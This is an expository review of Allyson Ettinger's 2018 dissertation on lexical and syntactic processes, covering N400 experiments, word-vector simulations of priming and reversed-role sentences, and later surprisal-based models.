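# Allyson Ettinger's 2018 dissertation on language processing in humans and machines

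## The question and the argument of the thesis

Allyson Ettinger's *Relating Lexical and Syntactic Processes in Language* (2018) is a doctoral thesis in linguistics from the University of Maryland. Colin Phillips and Philip Resnik advised it. Ettinger examines how accessing the meanings of individual words relates to using syntax, the grammatical structure of a sentence, to combine those meanings. Psycholinguists study how the brain does this, while engineers in natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with language, want machines that do it well. Ettinger works on both problems, using tools from each field in the other.

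The thesis has seven chapters. Chapter 1 introduces the main distinction, and chapters 2 to 5 use an engineering tool to model how people process language. Chapter 2 covers the choices that any such model involves, which are how to represent words, how to combine them, and how a context makes the next word easier to process. Chapter 3 simulates brain responses and reaction times, and chapters 4 and 5 deal with sentences in which the usual roles are reversed, as when a customer serves a waitress. Chapter 6 applies methods from neuroscience and linguistics to the representations that computer models build for whole sentences, and chapter 7 concludes the thesis.

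### Measures and tools

Most of the human evidence in the thesis comes from the N400, a negative brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Kutas and Hillyard reported it in 1980, using sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", whose last word drew a strongly negative response. Every content word produces an N400. According to *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, the response is large by default and shrinks when the context has already activated the word, so a small N400 usually means the word was easy to process. Researchers still disagree about what the N400 reflects. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes two views, that it reflects the difficulty of fitting a word into its context or the retrieval of whatever the context had not yet activated. Ettinger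 leaves this open and treats the N400 as a measure of facilitation, or how much easier a word has become to process, whatever the source.

Researchers measure which words people expect in a context by showing them the beginning of a sentence and asking them to continue it, without time pressure. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it, so if 80 out of 100 people continue with "stamp", its cloze probability is 0.8. Words with a high cloze probability usually produce a small N400. The thesis is mostly about the exceptions, because a mismatch between this quick brain response and people's unhurried answers suggests that the response reflects something less than full understanding.

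Semantic priming is a simpler effect that doesn't require a sentence. People respond faster to a word when a related word comes just before it. *Positive mood enhances accessibility of unrelated concepts in the first language* gives the example that people respond faster to "cat" after "dog" than after "table".

The engineering tool is the word vector, a list of numbers that represents a word and that a program learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. Landauer and Dumais popularised the idea in cognitive science in 1997. Their method counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph of a large collection, takes the logarithm of the counts, and divides by the word's entropy, which is high for words spread across many paragraphs. It then compresses the resulting table into fewer dimensions. Newer methods train a neural network to predict a word's neighbours and use the network's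 internal weights as the vector. Both approaches give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, though a single number in a vector rarely has a meaning that anyone can identify.

Ettinger compares vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. For two vectors *v* and *w* with *n* numbers each:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2}}$$

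The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the two lengths, so that only the vectors' directions affect the result. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, "robin" is (3, 4), "bird" is (4, 3) and "tree" is (5, 0), all of length 5. For "robin" and "bird", the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 = 25 gives a similarity of 0.96. For "robin" and "tree", the sum is 15 + 0 = 15, which gives 0.60. The simulations use the cosine to represent facilitation, since an incoming word should be easier to process the more it overlaps with the context.

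### Lexical and message-based processes

In the thesis, a lexical process responds to the individual words of a context but not to the syntax that relates them. A message-based process uses syntax, word content and world knowledge together. World knowledge might well play some part in lexical processes too, so the two differ in whether syntax influences them.

Negation gives a clear reason for drawing the line. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed people sentences in pieces ("A sparrow / is not / a vehicle") and asked them to judge each one true or false. The more negative brain response came from false endings in affirmative sentences but from true endings in negative ones. The N400 is larger for the true "A robin is not a tree" than for the false "A robin is not a bird", as though the "not" were missing. Fischler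 and colleagues concluded that readers first understand the proposition without the negative and then deny it. Ettinger points to an explanation that requires even less of the reader, which is that "robin" and "bird" are closely related words. A process that only compared "robin" with the last word would favour "bird" by 0.96 to 0.60 in the invented example, whatever words came between them.

Something similar can happen without negation. Ettinger reviews a 1989 experiment in which Duffy, Henderson and Morris timed people as they named a word aloud. People named "mustache" faster after a context with both "barber" and "trimmed", and the gain was the same size whether the barber did the trimming or a woman did it while talking to the barber. But when Morris tracked readers' eye movements in a 1994 follow-up, the gain appeared only if the barber did the trimming. The two studies are hard to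 compare because they used different measures, but together they suggest that both kinds of process are at work.

A weakness of the robin result is that hardly anyone would ever say that a robin is not a tree. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, wrote 320 sets of sentences, had people rate how natural each version sounded, and kept the 120 sets with the most natural true negated versions and the 120 with the least natural. True negated sentences in the natural group, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", averaged 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness. Those in the other group, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", averaged 1.93, although raters judged both kinds to be true. In recordings from 24 readers, false words drew a larger N400 than true words in the natural negated sentences, as in affirmative ones, but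 true and false words drew similar responses in the unnatural negated sentences. So "not" can affect the N400 when there is a sensible reason to say it. Nieuwland and Kuperberg also note that their word pairs probably differed less in association than "robin" with "bird" and "tree", which would have weakened any effect of a lexical process.

Later work has shifted from naturalness to predictability. Spychalska, Haase and Werning (2025), in *To predict or not to predict*, had people check sentences against pictures that allowed either one likely continuation or several. When there was one, false words drew a larger N400 than true words in both affirmative and negative sentences. When there were several, true words drew the larger N400 in both. Farshchi and Paradis (2025), in *Predictability effects in the processing of negation*, also found a smaller N400 for expected words in negated sentences,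 but the bad endings were out of place rather than false, so word association could still explain the result. Farshchi (2026), in *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts*, addresses this problem by using opposites. After a description of a patient deeply asleep, "the patient was not asleep" produced a larger N400 than "the patient was not awake", although a purely lexical process should, if anything, have favoured "asleep". The data come from only 15 participants so far.

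Other evidence conflicts with this, so it is still in dispute when "not" takes effect. *Informative Use of Negation*, from the University of Delaware, reports that "not" did not affect the N400 even when people had to guess the meanings of invented words, a task in which "not" is a valuable clue. *"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024) describes an experiment in which people first took a negated adjective as affirmative and later moved towards the opposite meaning without fully reaching it. The thesis needs only the weaker claim that the N400 sometimes reflects the message and sometimes the words, and that claim looks safe.

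It is less clear what a lexical process is, and Ettinger considers two possibilities. It might be passive association, in which reading "waitress" automatically makes "served" more available. Or it might be active interpretation without syntax, in which the brain works out what waitresses and customers typically do but doesn't register who is doing it to whom. With the passive account, there is no need to explain why a brain that is interpreting a sentence would use world knowledge but ignore grammar. This account also fits evidence in chapter 5 that lexical effects dominate when readers have had little time.

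One objection to the passive reading is that ordinary priming fades fast, sometimes after a single intervening word, whereas these effects last across a sentence. Duffy, Henderson and Morris suggested that understanding a sentence keeps its words active for longer. Ettinger thinks such a mechanism could exist but is not certain what it is, and she adds that this influence from the sentence would make the process less than fully passive. In 2013, Lau, Holcomb and Kuperberg found some evidence for an active reading, since priming of the N400 was stronger when related words were a more reliable guide to what came next. But their contexts were single words, so we may learn little about sentences from them. Ettinger does not decide between the two readings, and her simulations could not have done so, because they average the vectors of the context words and an average could represent either.

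### The argument about machines

A language system need not have lexical or syntactic processes. Ettinger's example is sentiment analysis, such as deciding whether a product review is favourable. A program could attempt this by counting letters and exclamation marks. It would do better by looking for words such as "loved" and "terrible", but it could still misread sarcastic reviews. A person would understand the review in the same way whether they next had to rate it or come up with a witty reply. Ettinger thinks machines should likewise build representations of meaning that serve many tasks. Such a system would have less to learn for each new task, and superficial cues would mislead it less often.

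Ettinger argues that there is reason to model language machines on people, because language is a human system and engineers judge a machine's output by whether it resembles what people would say or find acceptable. A familiar objection is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and in some ways fly better than birds. Ettinger replies that success means something different for language than for flight. A machine can translate between more languages than any person and search far more text, but those are gains in scale and speed, and the quality of each answer is still judged by human standards.

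This reply is sound, but it covers only a system's answers, and two systems can give equally humanlike answers while arriving at them quite differently. Ettinger more or less grants this in the final chapter, accepting that a solution unlike the human one is possible in principle. The remaining argument is practical. People are the one known example of a system that has learned to combine rich word meanings, so they are a sensible place to look for ideas.

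Ettinger doesn't want machines to copy everything the brain does. The brain has to interpret words as they arrive, which is probably why the N400 sometimes doesn't reflect a "not". A machine that receives the whole sentence at once could skip this shortcut and compute the final interpretation directly. Yet Ettinger observes that the systems of 2018 were best at these shortcuts. A common method was to represent a sentence as the average of its word vectors, which discards word order. Recurrent neural networks, the main alternative, process one word at a time and update a running record, usually with no explicit syntax.

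Both halves of the research programme follow from this. If word vectors are good at association but insensitive to syntax, they make a reasonable model of a human process with the same profile. Since neuroscientists and linguists already know how to separate word association from sentence meaning in people, their methods can show how far a machine gets beyond association. The two halves are more independent than the thesis suggests, since word vectors could be an excellent model of human priming even if engineers had no reason to imitate people.

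### Objections and replies

Ettinger takes seriously the possibility that there is too little core meaning to be worth extracting. Most of the work in any real task might lie in the reasoning that comes afterwards, or all tasks might share very few components. Ettinger answers that, to the extent that meaning exists independently of any task, a machine must represent it in the long run to understand language. This does not show that such meaning exists. Ettinger also conceded in 2018 that, in practice, trying to extract meaning as such often brought "little or no gain" over building a system for each task.

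That remark is out of date, because a single general-purpose language model now translates, classifies reviews and answers questions, jobs that once had separate systems. The bet on generality has succeeded. It is less clear whether the bet on composition, the combining of word meanings into the meaning of a sentence, has too, because we can't tell from a model's success across many tasks whether it combines meanings by anything like the syntactic route Ettinger had in mind.

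Another objection is that word vectors capture association and not meaning. "Eat" and "hungry" appear in similar contexts without meaning the same thing, and a program can't learn what a cat looks like from text alone. Ettinger largely agrees, but argues that the vectors suit chapters 3 to 5 because those chapters need a model of association. People may even form their own associations in a comparable way, by repeatedly encountering words together. This answers the objection for those chapters, but doesn't help an engineer who wants to build sentence meanings out of the same vectors.

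There are also technical objections to using vectors. Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity does not behave like distance, partly because it need not be the same in both directions. Others have pointed out that one vector per word deals poorly with words that have several meanings. Ettinger answers that vectors need not have either fault, since one can use asymmetric measures or give a word several vectors. She is right, but the simulations use plain cosine and one vector per word, so both objections still apply to them.

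The objection Ettinger comes closest to conceding is the computer scientist Ray Mooney's, that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. A list of numbers of fixed length has to represent a sentence of five words or fifty, including who did what to whom. Ettinger allows that this may be a fundamental limit and suggests vectors of variable length as one possible solution. The objection hardly matters for the models of human language processing, where the averaged vector is supposed to lose the syntax, but it matters a great deal for chapter 6, which looks for syntactic information in fixed-length sentence vectors.

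## Simulating N400 and priming data with word vectors

In chapter 3, Ettinger tests whether word vectors can reproduce human data without syntax. She starts with a well-known N400 experiment whose result was originally explained by prediction, then turns to a large collection of reaction times for word pairs.

### The football, baseball and monopoly experiment

In 1999 Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas recorded the N400 while people read two-sentence stories with three possible endings. In one story a man scores a touchdown, and the next sentence is about how much he enjoys a good game of "football", "baseball" or "monopoly". "Football" is expected, "baseball" is unexpected but in the same category, and "monopoly" is unexpected and in a different category. Both unexpected words had a cloze probability of about zero. Federmeier and Kutas also split the stories in half by max cloze, the cloze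 probability of the most popular continuation, which measures how strongly a context constrains the next word.

*A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* cites correlations of 0.8 or higher between cloze probability and the N400. On that basis, unexpected words like "baseball" and "monopoly" should have drawn equally large responses. The responses to the two kinds of word were statistically indistinguishable in the weakly constraining stories, but in the strongly constraining stories, words like "baseball" drew a smaller N400 than words like "monopoly".

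Federmeier and Kutas explained this by assuming that the brain stores a word's meaning as a set of features, many of which it shares with other words in its category. A strongly constraining story leads the reader to predict "football", which activates the features of "football" in advance. When "baseball" arrives instead, some of its features are already active, so it is easier to process. A weakly constraining story produces no strong prediction, so it doesn't activate the features of "baseball" in advance. This explanation seems to require a message-based process, since the reader has to understand the story well enough to predict how it ends.

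They also considered whether words in the story might simply have primed the endings, but rejected the idea. Any associated words were in the first sentence, which seemed too far away for ordinary priming, and only about a third of the first sentences contained a word associated with the expected ending. Ettinger doubts both points. Other experiments suggest that lexical effects last longer in sentences than in lists of words, and people's judgements of which words go together may miss some relevant relations. Few people would call "touchdown" and "baseball" associates, yet both occur near other sporting words, so a brain that learned from such patterns might well connect them.

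### A rival model without prediction

Ettinger, Feldman and colleagues published the first version of the simulation in *Modeling N400 amplitude using vector space models of word representation* (2016). They used word2vec, one of the newer programs that learn vectors by predicting a word's neighbours. They trained it on about 2 billion words of web text to get a 100-number vector for each word.

The model has three steps. It picks up to four informative words from the story, averages their vectors into a single context vector, and calculates the cosine similarity between the context vector and each ending. The higher the similarity, the smaller the N400 that the model predicts. For chosen words with vectors *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, the context vector is

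$$C=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i}$$

where *a*ᵢ is the weight of each word. In an invented example with two numbers per vector and equal weights, "touchdown" is (5, 0) and "game" is (3, 4), so their average is (4, 2). If "baseball" is (4, 3) and "monopoly" is (0, 5), the similarities to the context are about 0.98 and 0.45. "Football" plays no part in this comparison. The words of the story make "baseball" easier to process directly, with no syntax and no predicted word in between.

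Ettinger and her co-authors tried two ways of choosing the words. The "anchored" method takes the four context words most similar to the expected ending and drops any with a similarity below 0.2, a cut-off they chose after looking at a few of the stories. The "agnostic" method takes the four rarest words, apart from people's names, because rare words tend to carry more information. They combined each method with two kinds of average, one with equal weights and one that gives less weight to words further from the ending. The unequal weights represent the possibility that a word's influence fades as the reader moves on.

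They ran these four settings on the 40 sample stories that Federmeier and Kutas had made available. (Ettinger later reused materials from the same experiment to test the language model BERT.) In every setting, all three kinds of ending were closer to the context in the strongly constraining stories than in the weakly constraining ones, including words like "baseball", whose smaller N400 in the strongly constraining stories had seemed to require prediction. Within those stories, these words were always closer to the context than words like "monopoly" but less close than the expected endings. In the weakly constraining stories, three of the four settings put the two kinds of unexpected word level or in reverse order, which roughly fits the lack of an N400 difference between them.

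The evidence is thin, as Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge by calling the simulation a "proof of concept". Each setting gives only six averages, one for each of three endings in two kinds of story, and the researchers did not test any of the differences for statistical significance. The anchored method with fading weights looked most like the brain data, but only if we assume that the N400 shrinks linearly as similarity rises, which is probably wrong. Expected words had a higher cosine in the strongly constraining stories, but their N400 was not significantly smaller there, perhaps because it was already close to its minimum.

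A more basic problem with the anchored method is that it uses the expected ending to choose the context words. A reader who has not yet thought of "football" can't know which words in the story are most like it, so this method may reintroduce prediction. Ettinger and colleagues reply that the model still compares each ending with the context words, not with "football". The agnostic method is the fairer test, and it also makes words like "baseball" easier to process in the strongly constraining stories.

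Even with the agnostic method, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart. A story that strongly suggests "football" will often contain words from football, so their average will lie near "football" and therefore near "baseball" as well. Ettinger considers this possibility and answers partly that the endings' similarities to the expected word form a different pattern from their similarities to the context. For instance, "baseball" words were about equally similar to the expected endings in both kinds of story. But Federmeier and Kutas would expect this too, since in their account the two kinds of story differ in the strength of the prediction, and the words themselves can be equally close. The simulation gives good reason to think they ruled out association too quickly. It doesn't count against prediction, and Ettinger says their interpretation remains possible.

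### Priming between single words

Six averages are too few to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, so Ettinger next used a much larger dataset, from single-word priming. The context in single-word priming is only one word, so there is also no need to decide how to combine context words. In *Evaluating vector space models using human semantic priming results*, Ettinger and Linzen (2016) used data from the Semantic Priming Project, a database of responses from 768 people to more than 6,000 pairs of words. They also wanted a practical way to evaluate word vectors. Engineers often check vectors against people's ratings of how similar two words are, but each rater has to decide what "similar" means, whereas priming reveals relations between words without requiring anyone to think about them.

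The database covers two tasks. In lexical decision, people decide whether a string of letters is a real word, and in naming, they read a word aloud. In each task, the second word of a pair appeared either 200 or 1,200 milliseconds after the start of the first, so there were four sets of results.

Ettinger and Linzen trained four sets of vectors on Wikipedia and a large archive of news text. Two came from word2vec and two from GloVe, a program that learns from how often words occur near each other across the whole collection. They trained each program once with a context of 5 words on each side of a word and once with 15. A wide context tends to group words by topic, while a narrow one gives more weight to grammatical similarity.

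They then used linear regression to predict response times. The baseline used only word frequency, because people respond faster to common words, and the full version added the cosine similarity between the two words of each pair:

$$\text{response time}=b_0+b_1\times\text{frequency}+b_2\times\cos(\text{first word},\text{second word})$$

The measure of success was *r*², the share of the variation in response times that the equation explains. Adding the cosine clearly raised *r*² only in lexical decision, and raised it more at 200 milliseconds than at 1,200. The paper charts the *r*² values without exact figures, on a scale that stops at 0.40, so even in the best condition, frequency and similarity together left more than half of the variation unexplained.

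All four sets of vectors did about equally well. When Ettinger and Linzen added random noise to one set, its advantage over the baseline disappeared, which suggests that the improvement came from information about the words. They also looked at particular relations, such as the 244 pairs of opposites and the 183 pairs from the same scene, like "ambulance" and "emergency", but these groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

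Ettinger takes the pattern as a sign that vectors capture fast, automatic association. Lexical decision probably draws more on a person's knowledge of words than reading aloud does, and 200 milliseconds leaves little time to form a deliberate expectation. If people learn associations much as word2vec does, the vectors should fit best where those associations have the most influence.

This is plausible, but Lau, Holcomb and Kuperberg (2013) point out in *Dissociating N400 Effects of Prediction from Association in Single-word Contexts* that people doing lexical decision may check whether the second item matches the first in meaning, since that can help them decide whether it is a word. This check would also make similarity matter more in lexical decision than in naming, without any automatic association. It is less clear why the check would make similarity matter more at the shorter delay.

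Lau and her co-authors avoided the shortcut by asking 32 people to press a button only when they saw the name of an animal. The related pairs were strongly associated, meaning that at least half of respondents in earlier surveys had answered the first word with the second. Only 10% of the pairs in the first block were related, compared with 50% in the next, so the first word of a pair predicted the next word much better in the second block. The difference in the N400 between related and unrelated words rose from 0.48 microvolts in the first block to 1.61 in the second. Passive association alone should have produced the same amount of priming in both blocks, because the test pairs were equally associated.

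Prediction therefore seems to have accounted for most of the priming in the second block. The effect in the first block was smaller but statistically significant, so passive association may also have contributed. Timing may reconcile this with Ettinger's result. In this experiment the second word came 600 milliseconds after the first, and Lau and colleagues note that in earlier studies the proportion of related pairs often made no difference at short delays. Association may therefore dominate at 200 milliseconds, and prediction may contribute more as people get more time.

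Both influences may also operate within sentences. In *Additive Effects of Repetition and Predictability during Comprehension*, Chow, Lago and colleagues (2014) had 24 people memorise short lists of words and then read sentences that contained some of them. A word's N400 was smaller when people had just seen the word, and also when the sentence made it more predictable. The two reductions added up, which suggests that recent words and sentence context help independently. But seeing the same word again helps more directly than seeing a related one, so the result supports Ettinger's model only by analogy.

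### Similarity against surprisal

Since the thesis, language models have provided a stronger rival to vector similarity. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$S(w_i)=-\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Surprisal can distinguish between words that a cloze test can't tell apart. If 100 people complete a story and none writes "baseball" or "monopoly", both words get a cloze probability of zero, even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other.

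This allows another explanation of the 1999 result, in which "baseball" is the more probable of two improbable words. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) provides some support, since two recurrent neural networks gave lower surprisal to words related in meaning to the most popular ending than to unrelated words, even after controlling for cloze probability.

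Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021), in *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, compared surprisal and similarity directly. They used N400 recordings from 44 people reading sentences with four kinds of ending, such as "It's hard to admit when one is" followed by "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". They took surprisal from a recurrent network and from GPT-2, a transformer, which can use every earlier word directly. GPT-2's surprisal predicted the N400 better than the recurrent network's surprisal or cloze probability did. *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) also reports that information from text predicts the N400 better than human judgements of predictability.

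The researchers then added the cosine between each ending and the average of the preceding words, which is close to Ettinger's measure. This improved predictions based on the recurrent network's surprisal but not those based on GPT-2's. GPT-2's surprisal correlated more strongly with similarity (−0.48) than the recurrent network's did (−0.20), so the cosine may have been redundant because GPT-2's predictions already included something like word association.

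In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues go further, arguing from a later comparison that the effects of expectation, plausibility and similarity can all be explained by how predictable a word is. They tested surprisal from GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, against similarity from two sets of word vectors, and surprisal best accounted for the N400. They also cite a 2005 experiment in which Coulson and colleagues put related words such as "tin" and "aluminum" into sentences. When the sentence made no sense, the relation still reduced the N400, but by far less than when people saw the two words on their own. Whether the sentence made sense affected the N400 much more than the relation did.

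Word association has therefore not held up as a complete explanation of the N400. *Strong Prediction* lists Ettinger's 2016 paper among works that propose such an explanation, but Ettinger and colleagues wrote only that averaged context words probably underlie the N400 "under some circumstances". That claim survives, because a better statistical fit for surprisal doesn't show how the brain arrives at its expectations, and GPT-2's predictions seem to depend partly on which words are related. The averaged cosine also remains in use as a model of lexical priming alone, as in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (2023), which applies it to Dutch sentences.

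It is hard to settle the matter with stories like the one about football, because the words that make an ending predictable are often also related to it. A sharper test keeps the same words and changes only who does what to whom. If the words are weighted equally, their averaged vector is identical for both versions, so it can't explain any difference in the N400 between them.

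## Simulating sentences with reversed roles

In 2015 Chow, Smith, Lau and Phillips recorded brain responses to sentences such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" and to the reversed version, "which waitress the customer had served". Customers don't normally serve waitresses, and the verbs had an average cloze probability of 0.25 in the sensible sentences and zero in the reversed ones. The N400 should therefore have been larger for the reversed sentences, but there was no significant difference. Instead, the P600, a positive brain response that peaks about 600 milliseconds after a word appears, increased. Researchers had mostly linked the P600 to grammatical errors, but the reversed sentences are grammatical.

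### Conflicting evidence from people

Earlier experiments had found the same pattern. In 2004 Hoeks, Stowe and Doedens used Dutch sentences like "The javelin has the athletes thrown" (translated word for word). These increased only the P600, but replacing "thrown" with "summarized" increased the N400 as well. The N400 seemed to depend on whether the verb suited the nouns, regardless of which noun was its subject.

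According to most theories of this effect, readers briefly form a plausible interpretation from the content words, such as athletes throwing a javelin. The N400 stays small because the verb fits that interpretation, and the P600 appears when the syntax contradicts the interpretation. This account matches Ettinger's active reading of a lexical process. Chow and her co-authors proposed instead that readers quickly work out which nouns belong with the coming verb, but need longer to use the nouns' roles to predict the verb.

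Two later experiments found that reversing the roles can affect the N400 under some conditions. In 2018 Chow, Lau, Wang and Phillips used Mandarin, in which both nouns can come before the verb. They moved a phrase such as "last week" from the start of the sentence to just before the verb, which lengthened the gap between the last noun and the verb from 600 to 1,800 milliseconds. With the longer gap, reversed sentences produced a larger N400 as well as a larger P600. A companion experiment found this N400 effect only when the context made a particular verb fairly predictable.

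Also in 2018, Lara Ehrenhofer ran an experiment almost identical to the waitress one, but with pairs of nouns that suggest a likely verb in either order. For example, cowboys ride bulls, and bulls gore cowboys. This time the reversed sentences drew a larger N400 without any added delay. Ettinger warns in a footnote that this result is less certain than it looks. The first report gave a significant effect both for this experiment and for a companion experiment on nouns, but later reports gave only an overall effect across the two, with no sign that they differed. That is compatible with an effect in each experiment but doesn't establish it. Ettinger assumes in her simulations that the first report was right.

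### A network that depended on its training sentences

Before building her own models, Ettinger examined a 2017 model by Brouwer, Crocker, Venhuizen and Hoeks. They based it on the Retrieval-Integration theory, in which the N400 reflects retrieving a word's meaning from memory and the P600 reflects integrating that meaning into the sentence. Retrieval feeds directly into integration, so the theory doesn't need a separate process that looks for plausible interpretations.

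The model is a recurrent neural network with two modules. After each word, the retrieval module produces a vector for that word, and the integration module produces a representation of who did what to whom. The simulated N400 is the change in the retrieval module's internal activity from one word to the next, and the simulated P600 is the same measure for the integration module. The network reproduced the Dutch results for javelins and athletes.

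Brouwer and his co-authors had trained the model on 16,000 artificial sentences. Half described ten typical events, such as a player scoring a goal, each 400 times in the active voice and 400 times in the passive. The other half combined each of 10 verbs with every pairing of 20 nouns in the two roles, once in each voice. Each typical event therefore appeared 401 times as often as an unusual one. All the test sentences were in the training data.

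Ettinger rebuilt the network and got the same results, including 100% accuracy in working out who did what to whom. She then varied the training data:

| Training data | Comprehension | Simulated N400 | Simulated P600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | Matches people | Matches people |
| Typical events only | 25% | Matches people | Resembles the N400 |
| All combinations only | 100% | No clear differences | No clear differences |
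| Test sentences held out | 100% | Pattern changes | Follows active or passive voice |

When trained only on typical events, the network did not need grammar to identify them. "Javelin", for example, appeared only in sentences about athletes throwing javelins, so that noun alone identified the event. The 25% of test sentences that the network still interpreted correctly were the sensible ones, which had appeared in its training. When the test sentences were held out of training, the network did interpret new sentences correctly, but its simulated P600 no longer differed between sensible and nonsensical sentences.

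The held-out test also has a weakness. Ettinger had to remove the typical events in the passive from the training data, because these were the sensible test sentences, and this left active sentences far more common than passive ones. The simulated P600 followed that imbalance. Training on the passives of some events and testing on those of others would have been cleaner.

Ettinger's results remove most of the simulation's support for the theory's account of the P600, but they don't show that the theory is false. The theory doesn't specify how often people read about particular events, and the same two modules might generalise after more realistic training. The Mandarin delay result is a more direct problem for the theory, since it shows that the N400 can itself reflect who did what to whom.

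Brouwer's group has kept the theory and published a revised network in 2021. Li and Ettinger object in *Heuristic interpretation as rational inference* (2023) that this version also learned from artificial sentences. Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, including Brouwer, acknowledge in *The P600 as a continuous index of integration effort* (2023) that researchers still disagree about which of the two responses reflects integration.

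### Choosing between cues

In a 2016 reply to Chow and her co-authors, Gina Kuperberg argued instead that readers infer the event from whichever cues are most reliable. For "which waitress the customer had", the full set of cues doesn't point strongly to any event, but the words "waitress" and "customer", in that order and in a restaurant context, point to serving.

Ettinger turned a simplified version of this into a calculation. Her simulated reader either uses the nouns' grammatical roles or ignores them, depending on which gives the less ambiguous prediction. She measured ambiguity mainly by entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more events:

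$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

With the waitress as subject, Ettinger gave "serve" a probability of 50% and ten other verbs 5% each, for an entropy of 1.84. With the customer as subject, she made eleven verbs equally likely, for an entropy of 2.40. Ignoring the roles gave an entropy of 2.14 for both orders. The reader uses the roles only when this lowers the entropy, so the reader uses them when the waitress is the subject and ignores them when the customer is. The prediction is "serve" in both cases, so the reversal has no effect on the N400. For the cowboy and the bull, using the roles gave 1.84 in both orders and ignoring them gave 2.06, so the reader always uses the roles and is surprised by a reversed verb.

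The calculation shows that Kuperberg's idea can produce both results, but Ettinger invented the probabilities. The contrast was much weaker in the real sentences. The contexts in Chow's experiment averaged a max cloze of .29 in the sensible order and .22 in the reversed order, so neither order strongly suggested one verb. Ehrenhofer's contexts averaged .35.

Ettinger found another difference by comparing word vectors. In Ehrenhofer's sentences, the last noun before the verb was more similar to the verb in the sensible order (.322) than in the reversed order (.288). In Chow's sentences the values were almost identical, at .322 and .323. Word association might therefore explain why only Ehrenhofer found an N400 effect, even though each reversed sentence contains the same words as its sensible version.

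### Four models of the same sentences

Ettinger used these differences to build four models, each of which calculates how much a context makes the verb easier to process. Two use only word vectors:

- The decaying-context model reuses the football model from chapter 3, with the four rarest context words and fading weights.
- The final-word model compares the verb only with the last content word before it.

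The other two models add cloze probability as a stand-in for message-based processes. No program of the time could match people's predictions, so Ettinger took the predictions from people. The graded model mixes the two kinds of information according to how strongly the context constrains the next word:

$$\text{facilitation}=M\times\text{cloze}+(1-M)\times\cos(\text{context},\text{target})$$

Here *M* is the max cloze of the context, "cloze" is the cloze probability of the word that actually appears, and the cosine uses an unweighted average of the context words. The context "The superintendent overheard which tenant the landlord had" has a max cloze of .63, for "evicted". The cosine for "evicted" is .38, so its facilitation is .63 × .63 + .37 × .38 = .54. Nobody continued the context with "complained about", so its cloze is 0. Its cosine is .25, so its facilitation is .63 × 0 + .37 × .25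 = .09.

In the threshold model, facilitation equals the word's cloze probability if max cloze is at least .4, and the cosine otherwise, so "evicted" would get .63. Ettinger took the threshold from the Mandarin study, in which the contexts that produced an N400 effect after a delay had cloze values of .41 and above. The idea is that predicting from the message is worthwhile only when the context narrows down the possibilities.

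The models also make different assumptions about whether readers had enough time to use the roles. In both English experiments, the word "had" came between the last noun and the verb, so the gap was 1,060 milliseconds, longer than one of the Mandarin gaps and shorter than the other. The final-word model makes sense if this is too short for readers to use the roles, while the threshold model requires it to be long enough.

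Ettinger simulated 24 readers per experiment, as many as in the originals. She also added Ehrenhofer's companion experiment, in which the critical word is a noun, as in "The queen wondered which maid had dressed the princess". Chow's experiment had found no N400 effect, and both of Ehrenhofer's had. The table gives the *t* statistic for each simulated difference, with 23 degrees of freedom, and its *p* value:

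| Model | Chow, reversals | Ehrenhofer, reversals | Ehrenhofer, nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying context | 0.416 (*p* = .681) | 0.243 (*p* = .810) | 0.829 (*p* = .416) |
| Final word | −0.596 (*p* = .557) | 2.26 (*p* = .034) | 2.72 (*p* = .012) |
| Graded mixture | 2.53 (*p* = .019) | 21.87 (*p* < .0001) | 17.46 (*p* < .0001) |
| Threshold | 1.58 (*p* = .127) | 53.92 (*p* < .0001) | 7.79 (*p* < .0001) |

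The final-word and threshold models match the human results in all three experiments. The decaying-context model never produces an effect, and the graded mixture produces one for Chow's sentences, where people showed none.

### How much the simulations establish

Ettinger had already seen the difference in last-noun similarity when she built the final-word model, so its success with the reversals is not surprising. Only the noun experiment was a new test. She also chose vectors with 50 numbers per word after finding that this length helped the models explain the human results.

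The significance levels depend on how much the simulated readers differ from one another. Ettinger gave each reader random noise that could only shrink an effect, whereas real readers vary in both directions. One *t* value is 53.92, far larger than one would expect from brain recordings of 24 people. The evidence against the graded mixture is a *p* value of .019 for Chow's sentences, compared with .127 for the threshold model, and more realistic noise could easily change that result. Ettinger acknowledges this and doesn't rule out the graded model, although she found no settings that made it work.

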